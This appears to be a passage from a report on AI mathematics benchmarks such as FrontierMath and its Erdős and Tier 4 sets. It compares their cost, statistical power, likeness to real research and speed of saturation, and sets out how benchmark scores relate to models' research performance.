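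Lean can't detect borrowing, because it checks neither citations nor originality. FrontierMath Erdős therefore relies on its problems being open. Even a specialist can be wrong about whether a problem is open. According to SiliconANGLE, Bloom hadn't known of the papers behind the ten Erdős solutions that OpenAI announced in October 2025. An overlooked solution is less likely for the 68 conjectures, because most are well known and many mathematicians have worked on them.

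It is still unclear how much GPT-6 Astra's proof for problem 571 draws on earlier work. Bloom considers it the most difficult of the five solutions. Mathematicians had already proved many special cases, and he expects they will need some time to work out how the new proof relates to those results.

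## Cost, number of problems and likeness to research

A program can mark a FrontierMath answer within 30 seconds, while mathematicians need time to understand a new proof. Quick marking limits the kinds of problems a benchmark can include, but the alternatives cost more or cover fewer problems. The table compares six designs.

| Benchmark | Problems | What the model submits | What is secret | Grader | Main exclusion |
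|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–4 | 338 | One exact number or other object | All but 12 problems and their answers, though OpenAI has many of them | Program with an answer key | Questions without a single exact answer |
| CritPt | 71 | Number, formula or Python function | Answers to 70 challenges | Program with an answer key | Experiments and open-ended explanations |
| HorizonMath | 113, or 101 according to Epoch AI | Exact formula, or a record-breaking or new object | Nothing | Program, plus a language model that enforces the rules | Proofs of general statements |
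| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 in July 2026 | Object or algorithm | Verifiers | Program, then a mathematician | Proofs of general statements |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | Lean proof or disproof | Nothing | Lean | Questions that are hard to state in Lean |
| First Proof | 10 per batch | Written proof | Problems and proofs, before the test | Experts | Results that need long proofs |

### What the problems cost

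In 2024, Epoch's job advertisements, apparently for FrontierMath, offered $300 to $1,000 per problem depending on quality, plus $2,000 a month for full-time writers. At the per-problem rates, the original 300 problems would have cost between $90,000 and $300,000. The project lead's salary of $200,000 a year would have added about $117,000 over the planned seven months.

Tier 4 problems cost much more. Scientific American's article on the Berkeley meeting put the reward at $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini couldn't solve. If Epoch AI paid that for all 50 problems, the rewards alone came to $375,000. Epoch also offered participants a travel stipend and had a panel of judges choose the best problem, partly by how long they expected it to resist AI.

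Humanity's Last Exam relied on a competition that offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, from a $500,000 prize pool. That averages $200 for each of the exam's 2,500 questions, though most won nothing. Many of the questions later had to be fixed or removed, but FrontierMath's answer key also contained errors despite higher pay.

Checking a benchmark costs extra. To compare models with people, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* guaranteed each contestant $150 for four and a half hours of work and offered $10,000 in prizes. AI can do some of the checking. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, Epoch began the 2026 audit after OpenAI found more errors than expected. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 picked out suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed.

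Benchmarks of unsolved problems have different costs. For Open Problems, Epoch AI says its main expense is paying mathematicians, because both the problems and the verifiers take a lot of work. The Erdős problems were already on Bloom's website, but testing one model on them can cost up to $300 per conjecture, or $20,400 in total. Epoch AI estimates that a solution costs roughly $10,000 on average at GPT-6 Astra's success rate of 3%. By comparison, an attempt at a FrontierMath problem can use at most a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at OpenAI's price for Astra's output.

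First Proof's main cost, about 15 days of expert time for each new system, doesn't shrink with cheaper computing.

Several important figures aren't public, including what OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, what its reviewers earned, what the audit cost, and the price of access to the Open Problems verifiers. No totals have been published for CritPt's authors or First Proof's referees either. Without these figures, it isn't possible to work out which design gives the most evidence for the money.

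Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that good benchmarks will take more time and money. Benchmarks usually consisted of text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that experts could finish in several hours. By May 2026, models had largely mastered such tasks, so designers now have to give up at least one of these features.

Some alternatives are still cheap. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit, labelled them, and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models got about 40% right. Designers can also use judges who are already doing similar work. At the 2025 IMO, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'.

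### What a small benchmark can show

A benchmark's problems are a sample of the problems its designers could have used. If they are like a random draw from a large pool, and a model would solve a share $p$ of that pool, the standard error of its score on $n$ problems is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This is the typical distance between the score and $p$. It is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it comes to 15.8 percentage points for 10 problems, 7.6 for 43 and 2.9 for 295. (Epoch normally leaves out the public problems, so its scores for Tier 4 and Tiers 1 to 3 rest on 41 and 285 problems, which makes little difference.)

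When two models attempt the same problems, only the problems that exactly one of them solves help show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each of these problems is like a coin toss. A split of five to nothing in favour of either model would happen by chance 6.25% of the time, and a split of six to nothing 3.1%. By the usual 5% standard, a model therefore needs a lead of at least six problems, and more if the other model solves some that the leading model fails.

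| Problems | Standard error at $p = 0.5$ | Smallest lead that can be significant | Lead needed if the models differ on a fifth of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 60 points | No lead is large enough |
| 43 | 7.6 points | 14 points | 16 points |
| 295 | 2.9 points | 2 points | 6 points |

In First Proof's third batch, ProofCouncil produced nine correct proofs and GPT-6 Astra produced seven, which is weak evidence that ProofCouncil is better. FrontierMath's Tier 4 can separate models that are far apart, and its Tiers 1 to 3 can show fairly small differences.

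The formula is unreliable for scores near zero. It gives a standard error of zero for a model that solves none of the 68 Erdős conjectures, wrongly implying that the score is exact. A model that could solve 4% of such conjectures would still fail all 68 about 6% of the time. One run of each model therefore can't show that GPT-6 Astra, which solved two, is better than the four models that solved none.

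Halving the standard error takes four times as many problems. For Tier 4, that would have meant adding 129 problems and paying nearly $970,000 in rewards, at $7,500 per problem. Using existing problems is much cheaper. Epoch AI describes OEIS Open, a set of 492 conjectures about number sequences, translated into Lean by software. At that size, the standard error is at most 2.3 percentage points, but nobody knows how much most of these conjectures matter to mathematics.

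### Why more runs don't replace more problems

Running a model again is easier than writing new problems, but it removes only part of the uncertainty. Suppose the model has its own chance of solving each problem, $p_i$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of these chances across problems, and let $w$ be the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, which measures luck within a run. After $k$ runs on every problem, the standard error of the average score is

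$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{w}{k}\right)}.$$

More runs make $w/k$ smaller, but $\sigma^2$ stays the same because it depends on which problems are in the benchmark.

Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the old Tier 4, which allows a rough estimate of $w$ and $\sigma^2$. The model solved 4 of the 48 private problems in both runs and another 4 in only one. Two runs disagree on a problem with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so $w$ is about half the fraction of problems on which they disagreed, or $4/96 = 0.042$. The model solved 6 problems in each run, so the total variance per problem for a single run is $0.125 \times 0.875 = 0.109$, which leaves 0.068 for $\sigma^2$.

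A single run then has a standard error of 4.8 points. Averaging unlimited runs would reduce it only to 3.8 points, the same as one run on about 78 problems. The estimate is rough because it depends on only four disagreements, and one run used the web app while the other used Epoch's own software.

Repeated runs are better for finding which particular problems a model can solve. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 74 in all six attempts, so its success in the official run was not a fluke. Repeating the test on the other four models would show whether they can ever solve it.

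In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used 32 runs of GPT-5 to study how much of the benchmark the models of the time could solve. Earlier evidence suggested that the share of problems solved at least once rises with the logarithm of the number of runs. If that trend continued indefinitely, a model would eventually solve every problem. Across all models and runs, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, and Epoch concluded that FrontierMath still left room for models to improve. But errors that Epoch later found in the answer key may explain much of the apparent limit on what models could solve.

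### What a checkable answer leaves out

According to 量子位, each Tier 4 author spends a few weeks on a short project in their own field, then condenses the result into a problem whose answer a program can check. The model starts from this problem, so it is given that an answer exists, what type of object the answer is, and that the problem contains enough information to find it. The author had to establish all of this first.

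First Proof's problems are lemmas from real research, but the models receive them as finished statements, whereas the original author had to decide what to prove. Daniel Litt, quoted in Epoch AI's paper on the Erdős problems, says that he often finds it much harder to work out what a key lemma should say than to prove it. First Proof therefore tests whether a model can prove a useful lemma, but not whether it would have thought of it.

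Building a theory is even harder to test with a checkable answer. The answer to the problem about the group $M_{23}$ is a polynomial with a certain Galois group, which a program can check. But it would be hard to write a problem whose answer was the idea of a Galois group. Somebody had to see that the symmetries of a polynomial's roots were worth studying, and the value of that idea became clear only as mathematicians used it.

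A final answer such as the last digit of $7^{100}$ also can't establish a general rule. Researchers often have even vaguer goals, such as explaining why two apparently unrelated quantities keep turning out to be equal. They have to decide what would count as an explanation, and when to give up or change the question.

FrontierMath Erdős and First Proof are closer to research because they require proofs, but in all six benchmarks, people choose the question before the model starts.

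AI can be tested on vaguer goals. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) gives the example of Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. The agent has to decide what needs doing, which no mathematics benchmark requires. But there is only one café, and its results also depend on things like location, weather and customers, so it would be hard to give two models the same test.

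### The case for narrow tasks

Narrow tasks are objective in that the same answer always gets the same mark. The mark can still be wrong, but developers can't gain by having their models write in a style that judges like. The tasks also cost little to rerun, so evaluators can test dozens of models and repeat the tests when the models change. They can even compare models released years apart, as long as the problems and grading stay the same.

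Epoch's article on classic benchmarks also argues that they can help explain why an AI system fails at a long, realistic task. The system may have misunderstood the goal, lost track of its work, used a tool badly, or been unable to reason through a problem, and it is often unclear which. A separate reasoning test can help to identify or rule out the last explanation.

Narrow tasks also resemble much of how people currently use AI. Polling by Epoch AI shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. For example, a mathematician who asks a model to calculate an integral has already chosen the question. A FrontierMath score is more relevant to that use than to a model working alone for a month.

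### Scores and research performance

Comparing FrontierMath scores with results on tasks closer to research is one way to see what the scores predict. The table lists the Tier 4 scores that OpenAI reports alongside its figures for Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific tasks that a model carries out on a computer, and Epoch's results for FrontierMath Erdős.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Terminal-Bench Science | FrontierMath Erdős |
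|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 64.6% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 52.6% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 21.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 22.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30.0% | Not tested |

The best model on Tier 4 is also the best on the other two tests. Among the other four models, Tier 4 scores are a poor guide to the other results. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same Tier 4 score, but Fable 5.1 does more than twice as well on the scientific tasks. Claude Opus 5 has the lowest Tier 4 score but beats two of the other models on those tasks. The correlation between the first two columns is about 0.66, which could easily be due to chance with only five models.

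The Erdős results show that even a very high Tier 4 score doesn't mean that a model can solve hard open problems within a modest budget. Claude Fable 5.1 solved nearly nine in ten of the Tier 4 problems and none of the 68 conjectures. An earlier model gave a similar result. GPT-5.4 Pro had the best scores of its time on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI reported that it solved none of the Open Problems in its first test. (Barreto and Price did use it to solve one.)

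Data from more benchmarks give a somewhat stronger link between mathematics scores and research. Epoch AI can combine many scores into a single index because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in different subjects. This pattern could reflect a general ability, in which case a mathematics score would be informative about research in other fields. It could also arise because developers work on many subjects separately before each release. Epoch leaves open which explanation is right and how its index relates to real-world effects.

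Scores in different subjects are also only loosely linked among the top models. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. It scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Mathematicians' use of AI has grown along with the scores. Epoch found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution. Part of the rise could come from a greater willingness to mention AI. The rise also can't show whether FrontierMath predicted the change better than other benchmarks would have, since scores were rising on almost all of them.

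### How long FrontierMath lasted

FrontierMath's difficulty was supposed to keep it useful for years. 量子位 reports that Terence Tao thought AI might not solve the hardest of the original problems for several years. The table shows some of the leading scores since the launch.

| Date | Version | Model | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1 | Best models at launch | Under 2% | Not yet released |
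| July 2025 | 1 | o4-mini | | 6% |
| October 2025 | 1 | GPT-5 Pro | | 13% |
| January 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 31% |
| March 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| Mid-2026 | 2 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | 2 | GPT-6 Astra | | 98% |

The July 2025 figure comes from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, and the Claude Fable 5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. 量子位 reports a Tier 4 score of 90% for Fable 5, which is one problem higher.

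Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, because Epoch corrected or removed many problems in between. GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from 35% to 73% when the version changed, so a large part of the jump between March and mid-2026 didn't come from better models. But the best Tier 4 score also rose within each version, from 6% to 38% in about eight months on version 1, and from 73% (GPT-5.5) to 98% (GPT-6 Astra) on version 2.

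HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, written when the record for Tiers 1 to 3 was 50%, reported that Epoch's team expected FrontierMath to become saturated within a year or two. Tier 4 got there in about six months. When it came out in July 2025, models had solved only three of its problems, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated. (Astra's own score was below 100% because it missed a problem that other models had solved.)

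Lucky guesses can't explain this rise. If $g$ is 1%, a model that can't solve any of the 41 private problems gets less than half a point on average. A leak of the reference answers probably doesn't explain it either. OpenAI has some of the Tier 4 solutions, but Anthropic has none, and its Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 problems.

Shortcuts could explain some of the earlier successes, but probably not the last one. The last unsolved problem was by Jay Pantone, who had found numerical shortcuts in GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to two of his other problems. He said the model's solution to this one was quite close to his own. The benchmark stopped being useful for comparing the leading models mainly because they could now solve its problems.

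Under the six-problem rule, this happens roughly when a model fails only five problems, because no later model can then lead it by six. On 41 problems, one run of each model therefore can't show that any model is better than one that has solved 36. Claude Fable 5 had reached that point by mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out. The corresponding score is 98% on the 285 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, but only 50% on ten problems. A small benchmark can therefore stop distinguishing the best models while they still fail a large share of its problems.

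Designers can avoid a fixed top score by asking for the best possible result instead of a correct one. Epoch's article on classic benchmarks mentions AlgoTune, which measures how much AI can speed up numerical programs, and PostTrainBench, which measures how well it can train other models. HorizonMath's problems that ask for a new record work similarly. There is still a limit to how fast a program can run or how small an area some triangles can cover, but usually nobody knows what it is. If scores stop rising, it can be hard to tell whether the models have stopped improving or have reached that limit.
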